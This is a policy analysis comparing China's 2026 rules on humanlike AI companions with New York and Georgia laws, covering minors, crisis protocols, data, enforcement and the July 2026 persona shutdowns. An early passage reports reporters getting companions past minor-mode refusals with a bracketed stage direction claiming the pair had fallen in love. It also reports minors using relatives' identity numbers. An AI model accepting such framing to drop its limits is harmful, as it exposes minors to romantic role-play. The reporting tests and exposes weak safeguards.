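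By late August, the app that is probably Maoxiang required a name and identity number to unlock its adult functions, but no face scan, so a relative's identity number was enough. 程 interviewed Zhou Qi (a pseudonym), a girl in her last year of junior middle school who has four accounts on a companion app. When the app began to require identity checks, she used her father's, mother's and sister's numbers. She spends two to three hours a day on it in term time and at least five in the holidays, and says her parents don't know.

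Evasion was even easier on six of the eight apps that 程 tested, which let users dismiss the prompt about minor mode with one tap. Southern Metropolis Daily's reporters also found a way around the restrictions from inside minor mode. When they asked characters to be their boyfriend, several refused. The reporters then typed a stage direction in brackets, saying that time had passed and the two had fallen in love, and several apps accepted the scenario. Even a correct age check won't keep minors from having virtual partners if the ban depends on a language model staying in the right role.

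Offering only a few approved characters, as Maoxiang now seems to do, is a more robust solution, but it also gives teenagers a reason to borrow an adult's identity card. Xiong Bingqi, an education researcher quoted by 程, finds the content in current minor modes thin and dull, and thinks the more important question is what AI should offer minors. Zhou Qi attributes the appeal of adult mode to its lack of a time limit and its stories, which are mostly about love.

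韩 (2026) notes in a Beijing News comment, *平台推擦边视频，“未成年人模式”不能有名无实*, that China's official guidance on minor modes doesn't settle who should switch them on or whether they are compulsory. A draft State Council regulation from September would change this by requiring children under 16 to use a minor mode for games, social apps and AI services that may affect their thinking, according to 央视新闻's *未成年人网络保护新规公开征求意见 25条细则织密制度之网* (2026). The draft also repeats the ban on virtual partners and relatives, which would raise the ban from a departmental rule to an administrative regulation. Neither change would stop a child from using a parent's identity number to get around the restrictions.

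### Older users

The rules for older people changed in the opposite direction between the draft and the final text. The CAC dropped the draft's ban on simulating a user's relatives or other people with a specific relationship to the user. The draft also required providers to help older users name an emergency contact, and to notify that person if the user's life, health or property was in danger.

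Article 15 of the final Measures is much milder. It requires only that providers give older users guidance, risk warnings and prompt help, and protect their legal rights. The Measures don't set an age for "older" users. Just Security reports that China has 323 million people aged 60 and over, and that more than half of them live without their children at home.

The ban on simulated relatives could have prevented some fraud. Fraudsters already pose as grandchildren who need money, and a fake grandson who chatted every evening would be more convincing than a stranger on the phone. But the ban would also have stopped a 75-year-old widow from choosing to hear an imitation of her husband, which a 50-year-old widow could still do. It would have fitted badly with Article 6, which encourages the use of these services to keep older people company. The final text seems right to let older people choose,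 though a duty to display risks is weak protection against a persuasive simulated relative.

Article 12 of the final rules broadens the draft's provision on emergency contacts. It requires providers to ask users of any age for necessary information, such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Neither New York's companion provisions nor Georgia's act has a rule specifically for older users.

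### From extreme emotion to a phone call

Providers need those contacts for Article 13, which sets out what to do when a user is in danger. In City-Yuwa's translation, the procedure has four steps:

1. The provider must identify safety risks facing the user in good time, while protecting the user's privacy.
2. If it finds that the user is having extreme emotional swings, the service must promptly produce replies that calm the user and encourage them to seek help.
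3. If it finds that the user is clearly in a situation that threatens life or health, such as attempting suicide or self-harm, it must intervene with suitable help. The same applies if the user is facing or has already suffered a major financial loss.
4. In either of those more serious cases, it must also promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

A chatbot can complete the second step by itself. The fourth step requires action outside the conversation, and Article 13 makes no exception for an adult who objects.

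The trigger for financial loss is the most unusual part. In the full text, major property loss is a separate trigger that applies even if the user is calm, although Latham & Watkins list it as an example of a life-threatening situation. The article doesn't specify an amount. Suppose a 40-year-old man tells his AI companion that he has lost his savings on shares and can't face telling his wife. If she is his emergency contact, the provider apparently has to tell her, or at least call her.

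The clause probably exists because of fraud. The draft required providers to have a system to protect against telecom fraud, and it required calls about danger to property only for older users. The final text extends those calls to all users. A call makes sense during a scam because it might save the money. After the loss, it protects the user much less and may reveal something they had good reason to keep private.

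The draft would have required a person to take over the chat when a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm. The final rules dropped this requirement. Article 13 requires intervention without specifying who or what intervenes, and the list of matters for the safety assessment no longer mentions human takeover. A provider can still have staff take over, or it can leave the conversation to the model while the provider contacts the user's family.

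Dropping this duty saves companies the cost of having trained people available at all hours, which a small startup could hardly afford. It also spares users the shock of finding a stranger in a private conversation. But users in crisis lose the judgment of a trained person, who could ask whether someone is with them or notice that a frightening message is a line from a role-play. Requiring a person to review the case before anyone calls the family would have kept some of that benefit without having someone take over the conversation.

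Many apps still needed major changes before July. In the Southern Metropolis Daily test, only Zhumengdao responded to extreme distress by showing a crisis hotline. The others offered simple comfort, and in one the character's inner monologue suggested that the user was only testing whether he would panic. Zhumengdao had an incentive to be careful. Shanghai's internet regulator had summoned it in June 2025 over content that harmed minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Even so, one of its characters agreed to a romance in minor mode.

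### The crisis protocols in New York and Georgia

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, as reproduced by Public.Law, bars anyone from operating an AI companion without a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the system detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline or a crisis text line, but the operator doesn't have to contact anyone.

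An earlier Assembly bill would also have covered possible physical or financial harm to others, according to its caption in LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A06767* (2025). That harm would come from a user who may hurt or cheat someone else, which is a different danger from the one addressed by China's financial trigger. The enacted section covers neither danger.

Georgia's protocol is more detailed and, like New York's, protects users of all ages. It must cover suicide, self-harm (including self-harm related to eating disorders) and serious injury from threats of violence. Operators must have reasonable ways to identify these risks, refer users to 988 or a similar service, and take measures against content that encourages or normalises severe harm. They must also have "escalation procedures" for severe or repeated signs of crisis. The act doesn't specify who receives an escalated case,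 and it expressly allows either automated or human responses.

Operators in Georgia must also publish a plain summary of the protocol and, each year, the number of crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in distress, that detection had improved, or that the system was producing more false alarms, for example from song lyrics. The count also leaves out people the system missed.

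The laws differ most in an emergency. Suppose a 30-year-old woman writes at 1 am that she has taken out her pills and can't go on. In New York, the companion has to give her the number of a crisis service. In Georgia, the operator must do that and follow its own escalation procedure, which may or may not involve a person. In China, the provider must intervene and contact someone she named when she registered. The Chinese rule could bring help to someone who wouldn't call a hotline. But it doesn't require the provider to call an ambulance, and her contact may live far away and not see the message until morning.

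### What providers may do with conversations

Chat records from a companion can contain years of private disclosures. Article 16 of the Measures requires providers to protect these records with encryption and access controls, and lets users copy or delete their chat history. Providers may not share conversations with third parties unless a law provides otherwise or the person with rights in the data clearly agrees.

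Providers need a user's separate consent to train a model on conversations that contain sensitive personal information, unless a law or regulation provides otherwise. Separate consent means agreement to that specific use, so a line in the general terms isn't enough. China's Personal Information Protection Law counts health and religious belief as sensitive, along with all personal information about children under 14. Article 17 of the Measures also requires parental consent before a provider handles those children's data at all. Providers must also audit how they handle minors' information.

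The draft was stricter about using data for training and sharing it with others. It required separate consent to train on any interaction data, sensitive or not, and a guardian's separate consent before a provider shared data from minor mode. The final text adds a right to copy one's history, which could help a user move to another service.

The narrower training rule helps companies, because everyday conversations are useful for improving a model. But it may be hard to apply. A complaint about a boyfriend can turn into an account of a miscarriage within two messages, and the provider has to separate the two. It will probably have to scan every chat to find out which ones it may use without separate consent. Deletion also has limits, since Article 10 requires providers to keep network logs as the law demands, and deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

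The American companion laws give adults no comparable rights to copy or delete their conversations. New York's new law limits how chatbots use information about minors, and its twelve-hour rule covers health information as well as other personal details. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, quotes Hochul as saying that chatbots will no longer be allowed to "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health. But the clause forbids using the information in an interaction, so a company could apparently still store it.

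### Protection that depends on reading private chats

Companies rely heavily on what users write to meet their duties to identify children and detect crises. The argument for reading conversations is strongest when nobody else knows a user is in danger, because a company that refuses to look misses the only warning and can't help. At the signing, Hochul described a 16-year-old who hid his suicidal intentions from his parents but told a chatbot, which encouraged him.

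The model already has to process every message to answer it, so automatically checking messages for signs of danger doesn't add a human reader. *从限制到调控* (2025), a law article by 刘晓春, argues that China's minor modes rely too much on restriction and lack information at every stage. It recommends using AI to recognise minors and risks more precisely, since AI has made that kind of analysis cheaper. Better detection might let a 16-year-old use more of a service than a blanket block would.

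But a detector also creates a record that a named person may be suicidal, addicted or under age. In China, that record can be stored with the person's identity number and a relative's phone number. The ban on sharing conversations has an exception for other laws, so authorities with legal powers may still be able to demand them. Articles 13 and 14 require providers to act "on the premise" of protecting privacy, but don't specify how to do both. People confide in companions partly because nobody else is listening. Someone who knows that mentioning a bad night could lead to a call to her mother may stop mentioning bad nights, and the detector would then miss them.

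False alarms make this worse. Suppose an app has a million users, of whom 1,000 are in danger in a given month. Its detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 900 people who are in danger and 9,990 who are not, so about 11 in 12 alarms would be false. These false alarms hardly matter if the app just shows a hotline number, but if it phones the family, it exposes the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who were not in danger.

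This favours a graded response, with a low threshold for showing a hotline and a much higher one for calling anyone. Article 13 partly does this by requiring that a danger to life be clearly evident before a call. New York and Georgia avoid most of the problem by not requiring calls, but a user in crisis may then be left with only a hotline number. Companies can choose to do more than the law requires. According to Just Security, OpenAI says its systems and trained reviewers may trigger a notice to linked parents when a teenager is in acute distress, so a person may well read what the teenager wrote.

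Age checks involve a similar trade-off, because the company learns either who the user is, from an identity card, or what the user talks about, from conversations it analyses to guess their age. Maoxiang's July version examined chats for signs of childhood but then let the user close the warning, so it intruded on privacy while giving children little protection. The industry commentator Zhang Shule suggested to Beijing Daily that suspicious accounts face random face scans. These would stop more children who use borrowed identity numbers, but they would also give companion apps their users' faces in addition to their private conversations. New York's demand for at least one anonymous or document-free option seems the better starting point for adults, though it may be easier to evade.

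Limiting what a chatbot retains protects privacy but can make a crisis harder to detect. If a 15-year-old in New York speaks of suicide on Monday and sounds strangely calm on Tuesday, the twelve-hour rule seems to bar the chatbot from using Monday's conversation to interpret Tuesday's. By its terms, the law doesn't override the 2025 crisis protocol, so an operator could argue that safety systems may still use earlier conversations. An explicit exception would be safer than relying on that argument.

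For most children, a parent is the right person to receive the warning, but some of those most in need of help are confiding about violence at home. Article 13 would alert a guardian or emergency contact even then. An exception for dangerous homes would help those children, but the provider would have to examine their conversations more closely to know when it applied.

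## Checks before launch and penalties afterwards

China relies mainly on reports that providers write about their own services, starting at launch. New York and Georgia require no report before launch and leave enforcement to the state attorney general, who can sue an operator that breaks the rules.

### A new app in Hangzhou

A startup in Hangzhou that wants to release a companion app in January 2027 has to start with a safety assessment, which is a review of its own service. Under Article 22 of the 2026 Measures, it sends the report to the CAC office of its province, Zhejiang, which shares it with other departments. City-Yuwa's translation of Article 23 lists what the assessment must concentrate on:

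- the safety measures the company has built
- how it handled its training data
- how it identifies users in extreme situations, responds and intervenes
- how many users it has, how long they use the service and how old they are
- its protections for minors and older people
- how it deals with complaints from users and the public
- whether it has fixed major safety risks that it found itself or that regulators pointed out
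- anything else that deserves close attention

An app that hasn't launched has no usage times, user ages or complaints to report, so its first assessment mostly covers plans. Article 23 also lists topics to report on without setting standards to meet. For example, the startup has to report how it detects suicidal users, but it doesn't have to show that it detects any particular share of them. 董 and 汪 recommend adding a mechanism for testing risks in advance, which suggests they don't think the present assessment does this.

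The startup also files its algorithm under the 2022 provisions and submits the app to the app stores. The stores must check the assessment and the filing, and act against apps that break the rules (Article 25).

None of these steps is official approval of the service. Article 22 requires the startup to submit a report, but it doesn't require the CAC office to reply, or even read it before the app goes live. In City-Yuwa's translation, the report is due "when" a provider launches a service, while Latham & Watkins write "before". In practice, an app distributed through a store needs its assessment before launch, because app stores must check for one before listing it. A companion that runs on a website may never go through a store, so it could reach its first users without any check from outside the company.

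The startup must repeat the assessment when it adds related functions or when new technology substantially changes the service. It must also do so when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when a safety risk could affect national security or the public interest. The CAC can add further triggers, and the provincial office can order an assessment by notice.

The user numbers are only one of several triggers for a report, although in Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), the AI commentator Tian Feng describes them as the threshold for submitting one. A startup with no users must still submit a report at launch. The duty is less clear for a small app that was already running on 15 July with, say, 50,000 monthly users. It is below both numbers and has launched nothing since, and the Measures have no transitional rule for existing services. Its provider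 may not have to report until it adds a feature or the CAC office asks for a report. The Measures also set no higher threshold, so growth alone doesn't trigger another assessment, even if an app goes from 100,000 monthly users to 50 million.

The provincial office reviews the reports on paper each year and verifies what they contain (Article 27). If it finds that a provider hasn't carried out an assessment as the Measures require, it must order the provider to complete a new one by a deadline, and it can inspect the company on site if necessary. The CAC also checks the algorithm filing every year.

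A provider that discovers a major safety risk must restrict functions or stop the service without waiting for the yearly review, and must keep records (Article 24). If officials find a fairly serious risk, or if something has already gone wrong, they can summon the company's legal representative or the person in charge (Article 29). At this formal meeting, called a *yuetan*, officials tell the company what to fix. The meeting isn't itself a penalty, but the company has to make the changes.

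### The testing sandbox

Article 28 directs the CAC and other departments to promote a "sandbox" platform for AI safety, a closed environment where companies can try out systems without exposing the public to them. The article encourages but does not require providers to use the platform for development and safety testing. In Economic Information Daily's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, supports using the platform. Fan also says the standards to accompany the Measures need more work, so it is unclear what a sandbox test would measure.

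The idea suits companions well. Simulated users could repeatedly say goodbye or describe a suicide plan in slang, and the company could fix any failures before real users encountered them. These tests would also supply some of the data that a first assessment lacks.

Companies also have reason to hesitate before using the sandbox, because the Measures don't promise that a test there will count towards the safety assessment or that officials won't use a bad result against them. Article 23 requires providers to report on major risks they found themselves, so a serious failure in the sandbox would presumably appear in the next assessment. The sandbox would be more attractive if officials promised not to punish companies for problems they find there and fix.

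### From a warning to closure

Under Article 30, if another law or administrative regulation already sets a penalty for what the provider did, the authorities apply that penalty. This matters most for personal data, because the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. A provider that trained its model on what users told it about their health, without their consent, could therefore face much larger fines than those in the Measures.

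Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 30 has three levels:

1. The authorities warn or publicly criticise the provider and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. They can also make it suspend new registrations or other related services.
2. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to stop providing the service, and they may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000).
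3. If the breach endangers people's lives or health and has harmful consequences, they add a fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $15,000 to $30,000).

Latham & Watkins write that the authorities "may" add the highest fine, but in City-Yuwa's translation only the middle one is optional.

The fines are low, but the CAC and its co-issuers set them as high as they could. A 2021 State Council notice limits new fines in departmental rules to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where a breach affects life and health and has harmful consequences. The amounts therefore probably don't reflect how seriously the CAC takes the harm.

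### Lawsuits in New York and Georgia

An operator in New York can launch a companion without telling any authority. If the operator breaks the 2025 provisions, the attorney general can sue under New York State Senate's *Section 1703* (2025). The court can order the operator to stop, impose a civil penalty of up to $15,000 a day and grant other remedies it thinks appropriate. Penalties go to a suicide prevention fund.

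The attorney general has to show that the product meets the three-part definition of an AI companion and that it lacked either the crisis protocol or the required notices. The section doesn't mention intent or injury. It also allows a suit against an operator that is "about to" break the rules, so the attorney general can act before a user is harmed.

A missing notice is easy to prove with a recording of a long conversation, but a weak protocol is much harder to prove because the law requires only "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* lists the method of detection among the things operators must decide for themselves. An operator whose system failed to detect a user's suicidal thoughts could argue that it had still made a reasonable effort.

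Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* confirms that these provisions create no private right of action, so users can't sue a company directly for breaking them. California's companion law does give users that right. Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) explains that New Yorkers can still sue under general consumer law over deceptive practices, but only the attorney general can act against unfair or abusive ones. A user whose companion claimed to be human might therefore be able to sue, while one whose companion made them feel guilty for leaving would more likely need the attorney general to act.

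New York's separate law on minors carries heavier penalties from 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Levy reports that courts could also shut a chatbot down or order the company to destroy data. The bill as introduced, published by the New York State Senate, extended the destruction orders to algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data, which could hurt a company more than a fine if its main asset is its model.

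Georgia's act also leaves enforcement to the attorney general. It sets a maximum civil penalty of $10,000 per knowing violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for each user affected. The attorney general can also recover compensatory damages and legal costs and ask the court to stop the violation.

The word "knowing" could matter a lot for children. An operator breaks some of the act's rules if it "reasonably should have known" that a user was a minor. An operator that honestly failed to notice could argue that it didn't break those rules knowingly and so owes no civil penalty, but it would still face damages, costs and a court order.

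The attorney general may also give a first-time offender 30 days to correct a violation if it involves no knowing misconduct, no sexual exploitation of a minor and no misconduct related to self-harm. Companies that qualify wouldn't normally owe the civil penalty, which applies only to knowing violations, but the 30 days give them a chance to avoid a lawsuit over damages and costs.

Riggall (2026), in *Ga. Law Expands Safeguards For Chatbot Users*, says Georgia's act bars private suits over violations of it. But the act preserves every other legal remedy, so parents could still bring the kind of case that Megan Garcia brought in Florida. China's Measures don't give users a right to sue either. They require providers to run a complaints channel, and a user who suffers harm can try a claim under the Civil Code.

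### Ten days without a crisis protocol

The table shows the maximum fine or civil penalty, excluding damages, that each companion law allows in a hypothetical case. An operator knowingly switches off its system for detecting suicidal users for ten days. During that time, one user writes about suicide, gets no help and is badly injured.

| Law | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| China | One fine at the highest level | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |
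| New York | $15,000 × 10 days | $150,000 |
| Georgia, one user affected | $10,000 × 10 days × 1 user | $100,000 |
| Georgia, 1,000 users affected | $10,000 × 10 days × 1,000 users | $100 million |

New York's maximum fine equals China's after two days and is five times as high after ten. Without the injury, China could fine the provider only if the case was serious or the provider refused to correct the problem, and the fine could not exceed 100,000 yuan. New York's maximum would stay the same.

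Georgia's result depends almost entirely on how many users were affected, and the act doesn't define who counts as affected. The app in the example has one affected user if only people in crisis count, but it might have thousands if everyone who used it without a working protocol does. A court would be very unlikely to award $100 million for ten days, and the operator could argue that such a large fine violates the constitutional ban on excessive fines. Still, the figure would give the attorney general a strong position in settlement talks.

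An earlier version of the bill, Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 540*, set a penalty of $1,000 per violation and capped each operator's total at $500,000. In the final act, the legislature raised the penalty to $10,000 per violation and removed the cap.

### Why suspension matters more than the fine in China

ByteDance or MiniMax could easily pay a $30,000 fine, but losing the service would hurt them much more. An app with 100,000 subscribers who each pay 30 yuan a month takes in about 100,000 yuan a day, so two days offline would cost it as much as the highest fine. A long suspension would also send users to competitors, because users become much less attached to a companion once they stop talking to it every day.

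The Chinese authorities can also act quickly. At the first level of penalties in Article 30, they can suspend new registrations along with issuing a warning. They can also order a closure without first going to court. A company can challenge the order, but it generally stays in force under Chinese law during the challenge. In New York and Georgia, the attorney general has to sue and persuade a judge to stop a service.

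An interruption can last for weeks, as it did for the companion app EchoMe. Southern Metropolis Daily's reporters tested EchoMe and other apps in April and May 2026 and found, among other problems, that several let users skip the minor mode with one tap. On 28 May, the internet office of Yuhang, the Hangzhou district where EchoMe's company is based, told the newspaper that it had pressed the company to take the app down and fix it. EchoMe was still unavailable on 21 July. The takedown came before the Measures applied, so local regulators already had ways to get an app withdrawn.

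### Enforcement so far

There seems to be no public report of a fine or a closure order under the 2026 Measures, though local offices may have warned companies or ordered corrections without announcing it. The yearly paper reviews have also had little time to produce results.

The CAC has been active against AI services, though mostly under other rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application* records a campaign that the CAC began on 30 April 2026. Its first results, on 6 July, involved Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiyu (MiniMax's Chinese company name). These results weren't enforcement of the Measures, which took effect nine days later.

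On 20 July, five days after the Measures took effect, the CAC said it was running a campaign whose targets included AI software with unsuitable personas and suggestive or vulgar content. This is closer to the subject of the Measures, but such content was already illegal. Southern Metropolis Daily's report on the announcement mentions no penalty. In the same article, Tian says Shanghai's internet office had removed 14,000 AI agents, which are personas of the kind users create on these platforms. Tian gave no dates, and most of the removals probably came before 15 July.

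The Measures did not seem to deter at least one companion app, Miaowu Xiaoshouji (roughly "Meow Phone"). The newspaper's reporters returned to it several times after the Measures took effect. It had added identity checks, but many of its public characters still had sexualised descriptions, including one presented as a 16-year-old girl.

The enforcement of China's labelling rules suggests how regulators might publicly enforce the companion rules. The labelling rules took effect in September 2025, and Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reported in late April that regulators had punished three platforms. The measures included inquiries, correction orders, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible. If the CAC takes as long to act on companions, its first well-publicised cases would come in about March 2027.

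New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has been able to sue under Section 1703 since November 2025. When the provisions took effect, WSHU (2025) reported that James would not hesitate to act against unsafe AI products. She does not seem to have sued under them in the 13 months since.

James has also sought chatbot safeguards without using the companion law. In December 2025, James and 41 other attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, urging them to add safeguards, according to MLex's *Major tech companies face push from US states for chatbot safeguards* (2025). In October 2026, James joined a group of attorneys general in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, the company Garcia had sued. *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they asked the court to require protections for children and for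 privacy if the company is sold, because a buyer could acquire millions of sensitive conversations and voice recordings.

The lack of lawsuits could mean that operators are complying, since a notice every three hours is easy to add, or that nobody is checking. Georgia cannot enforce its law until July 2027.

### Early checks or later lawsuits

According to Just Security, the American model may not catch deeper harm until a family sues, while the Chinese model can push companies into fast, blunt decisions. Its description of the American model fits the lawsuits that families have brought better than it fits the statutes, because New York and Georgia can both act before anyone is hurt. But their attorneys general lack information, because operators don't send them assessments or usage data. Georgia's yearly referral counts will fill only a little of that gap. An attorney general could also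 have investigators test the most popular apps, as the Chinese reporters did, which would cost very little.

Another weakness of late penalties is that a company without money can't pay a large fine or compensate a family, as the Character.AI bankruptcy shows. The threat of either also has less effect on a startup that expects to fail anyway. A check before launch works regardless of how much money the company will have later.

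There is fairly good evidence that companies in China are responding to the rules with blunt caution. The providers of three large assistants closed their persona features around when the rules took effect. In National Business Daily's *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, attributes the closures to high compliance costs and uncertainty about the risks. Xue says the definition of continuing emotional interaction is so vague that companies would rather stop a service altogether than risk a violation. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the platforms host too many personas to check one by one. Zhang thinks the hardest problem is the lack of a measurable standard for when a provider is inducing addiction or has to step in.

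In both explanations, unclear rules matter at least as much as the timing of the checks. A vague rule that a court enforces later could cause the same caution, especially in Georgia, where the possible penalty grows with every user and every day. A company with a million users might well decide that a companion feature isn't worth the risk. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at CCID, is less worried about the Chinese rules in Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026). Huang expects platforms to review personas before users can publish them, which would raise costs in the short term but drive out low-quality and sexually suggestive personas.

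An early check should reduce uncertainty by telling a company whether its service complies before it has users to lose. China's procedure doesn't do this very well, because the provider pays for an assessment and submits it but has no right to an answer, and officials can still decide a year later that its service induces dependence. The provider therefore bears much of the cost of a licence without the assurance a licence would give. A binding reply within a fixed period would help, though it would slow launches and require many more officials. It would also let the CAC, which polices political speech as well as emotional harm, veto any new companion.

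Self-assessment also has a problem, since the company describes its own product. An American lawsuit can force an operator to hand over internal messages and targets, such as a product manager's note about keeping lonely users online longer. These records are probably the best evidence of whether the company meant to make users dependent. Chinese officials can demand cooperation and inspect a company, but a yearly review on paper is unlikely to uncover such records.

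The Chinese system also depends on people noticing problems after launch, as the reporters did with EchoMe and Miaowu Xiaoshouji. Just Security notes that smaller apps kept running while the biggest platforms closed their personas almost overnight. If users move to the smaller apps, the checks before launch will have mostly affected the companies that were already the most careful.

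## What Chinese companies did in July 2026

The companies behind three of China's largest AI assistants closed the assistants' custom personas in the weeks before the 2026 Measures took effect. The Measures did not require this, because adults may still have virtual partners and relatives. ByteDance closed the personas in Doubao but kept its companion app, Maoxiang, open. MiniMax, which runs Xingye, had a compliance plan and expected no major changes to its business, according to Economic Observer's *你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* (2026).

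### Three shutdowns in about two weeks

The apps called their personas "agents". *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) explains that these included named assistants and tutors as well as role-playing characters and companions. Users had made some agents, and the companies had made others.

Tencent was the first to remove characters. Users of its assistant Yuanbao noticed in June that popular ones had disappeared, including Xiangliu from the series *Lost You Forever*, according to 东方财富网's *豆包、千问齐宣布：将于7月15日下线智能体功能！元宝已提前行动* (2026). Just Security dates the removal to 30 June. On 14 July, The Economic Observer still listed Yuanbao's agents among those about to close, so Tencent may have removed them in stages.

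| Service | Notice to users | Closed | Official reason | Chat histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | Unclear | By 30 June | Unclear | Unclear |
| Qwen: humanlike and user-made agents | 4 July | 10 July | "Feature upgrade and maintenance" | Inaccessible after closure |
| Qwen: all other agents | 4 July | 15 July | Unclear | Inaccessible after closure |
| Doubao: all agents | 3 July | 15 July | "Product function adjustments" | Available until 15 October |

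Doubao gave its users 12 days' notice, while Qwen gave six days' notice for the personas its users were most likely to care about. National Business Daily's *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026) reports Qwen's reason for the first step. Neither company mentioned the Measures in its official reason, though both finished closing their agents on the day the Measures took effect.

Doubao told users to save anything important by taking screenshots or exporting text, according to IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026). After 15 October, it would handle the data under its privacy policy, and nobody would be able to view or recover the conversations in the app. The Economic Observer says ByteDance would destroy the data, but Doubao's notice doesn't promise that, so it is unclear what the company still holds.

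Doubao had no button for exporting a whole chat history. One woman who had used a Doubao agent for more than a year estimated that she had tens of thousands of messages, which she would have to scroll through and tick one by one. The Measures give users a right to copy their chat history, but that right is of little use to someone with so many messages to select by hand. Qwen's users fared worse, because the company closed their personas five days before the right took effect.

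### How many people lost a persona

Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many people use these apps for companionship. The user totals in news reports include everyone who uses the app, even people who only ask it for recipes. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* puts Doubao's monthly users at 382 million in June. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) gives 528 million for the same month, but it counts the website as well as the app. By that count, Qwen had just over 200 million and Yuanbao had fallen below 100 million.

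The last public figure for Doubao's agents is from May 2024, when the app had more than 8 million agents and 26 million monthly users. This doesn't show how many people had companions, because some users had made several agents and an agent could be something else, such as a grammar tutor. The app has also grown almost fifteenfold since then. TMTPost's *千万人与豆包AI伴侣共度的最后一周* (2026) refers in its headline to ten million people spending a last week with their Doubao companions. That could be right, but ByteDance has published no data to check it against.

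Dedicated companion apps are much smaller than Doubao. Xingye averaged about 301,000 daily users in May 2026 and Maoxiang 257,000, according to a ranking that the Economic Observer cites. Even if only 1% of Doubao's users had a companion there, that would have been nearly 4 million people.

### Why close something the law allows?

The most direct evidence comes from a ByteDance employee who spoke anonymously to the Economic Observer. The employee said the Measures directly caused the closure because the compliance demands were very high and the risk was too great. According to the employee, Doubao had huge numbers of user-made agents for all kinds of purposes, and the company could not review them all before and during use, as the rules would require. Removing them before the deadline was the cheapest way to avoid the risk. The account is specific, but it comes from one person, and neither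 ByteDance nor Alibaba answered the newspaper's questions.

The same employee said ByteDance also closed harmless agents because some users had turned tools into romantic partners, for example by flirting with an agent built for practising spoken English. To rely on the exclusion for education tools, ByteDance would have had to monitor every language tutor to make sure users kept to language practice. This account supports the view of Xue Jun, who is outside the companies, that the vague definition drove the closures.

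In a report cited by 东方财富网, a second anonymous source, who works in AI content safety, offered a simpler explanation, saying the companies needed new safety assessments and hadn't finished them. If so, the companies might have restored the agents after completing the assessments, and Xinhua did call the closures a "suspension". But no report seems to show any of the three assistants restoring custom companions by early December, so unfinished assessments may explain the timing of the closures but not why the features stayed closed.

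Another likely reason is that children use the same app, though no company has said so. An Xu, a 15-year-old in Shanghai who spoke to The Information under a pseudonym, regarded her Doubao companion as family, "even as a lover". To offer such companions only to adults, Doubao would have had to sort hundreds of millions of users by age, and would inevitably have made mistakes. National Business Daily reports that Shanghai's internet office had already briefed nearly 100 platforms on the Measures and told them to check minors' identities strictly.

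Money probably made the decision easier. Users could chat with Doubao's agents for free, while the cost of running such agents rose sharply as companies added voice and images. A founder who had closed a companion startup in 2025 told the Economic Observer that at most about 30 percent of users who came for role-play or comfort returned the next day, and that few wanted to pay. Character.AI had about 12 million users when it filed for bankruptcy. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Huxiu's *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026).

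These figures show that returns were weak. The claim that ByteDance and Alibaba weighed those returns against the risk of a suspension order for their main product is again an inference, though the employee's remark about the cheapest option supports it. The founder also expected compliance costs to soar because of extra safeguards and human review. That fear may be partly based on an outdated draft, since the Economic Observer's list of "red lines" includes the compulsory human takeover that the CAC had dropped from the final version.

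He Qianggao, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, thinks ByteDance found the safest and cleanest arrangement by moving its companions into Maoxiang, which physically separates them from the general assistant. An app that combines the two has to satisfy two sets of rules with one set of controls. Alibaba had no separate companion app to point people to, and STAR Market Daily's *智能体新变化！* (2026) noted that Qwen had offered no replacement.

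### What users lost

Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days after losing him and compared the loss to parents forcing a couple apart, according to the Associated Press report *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026).

Other users describe both help and harm. A student surnamed Wang, who lives in Hebei province and has few friends at school, told Sixth Tone that her agent had acted as her psychologist late at night. A woman surnamed Chen had built an agent from recordings of her former boyfriend's voice and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She hoped to say things she had held back, but she became addicted, clung harder to the past and began to value the agent above her real memories of him. When it closed, she was overcome with grief, and she would gladly pay to have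 it back.

Chen is close to the kind of user the ban on inducing dependence was meant to protect, but the closure seems to have done little to reduce her attachment. She joined a group campaigning for users' rights, tried to move the character to Maoxiang and then paid another platform to create a new one.

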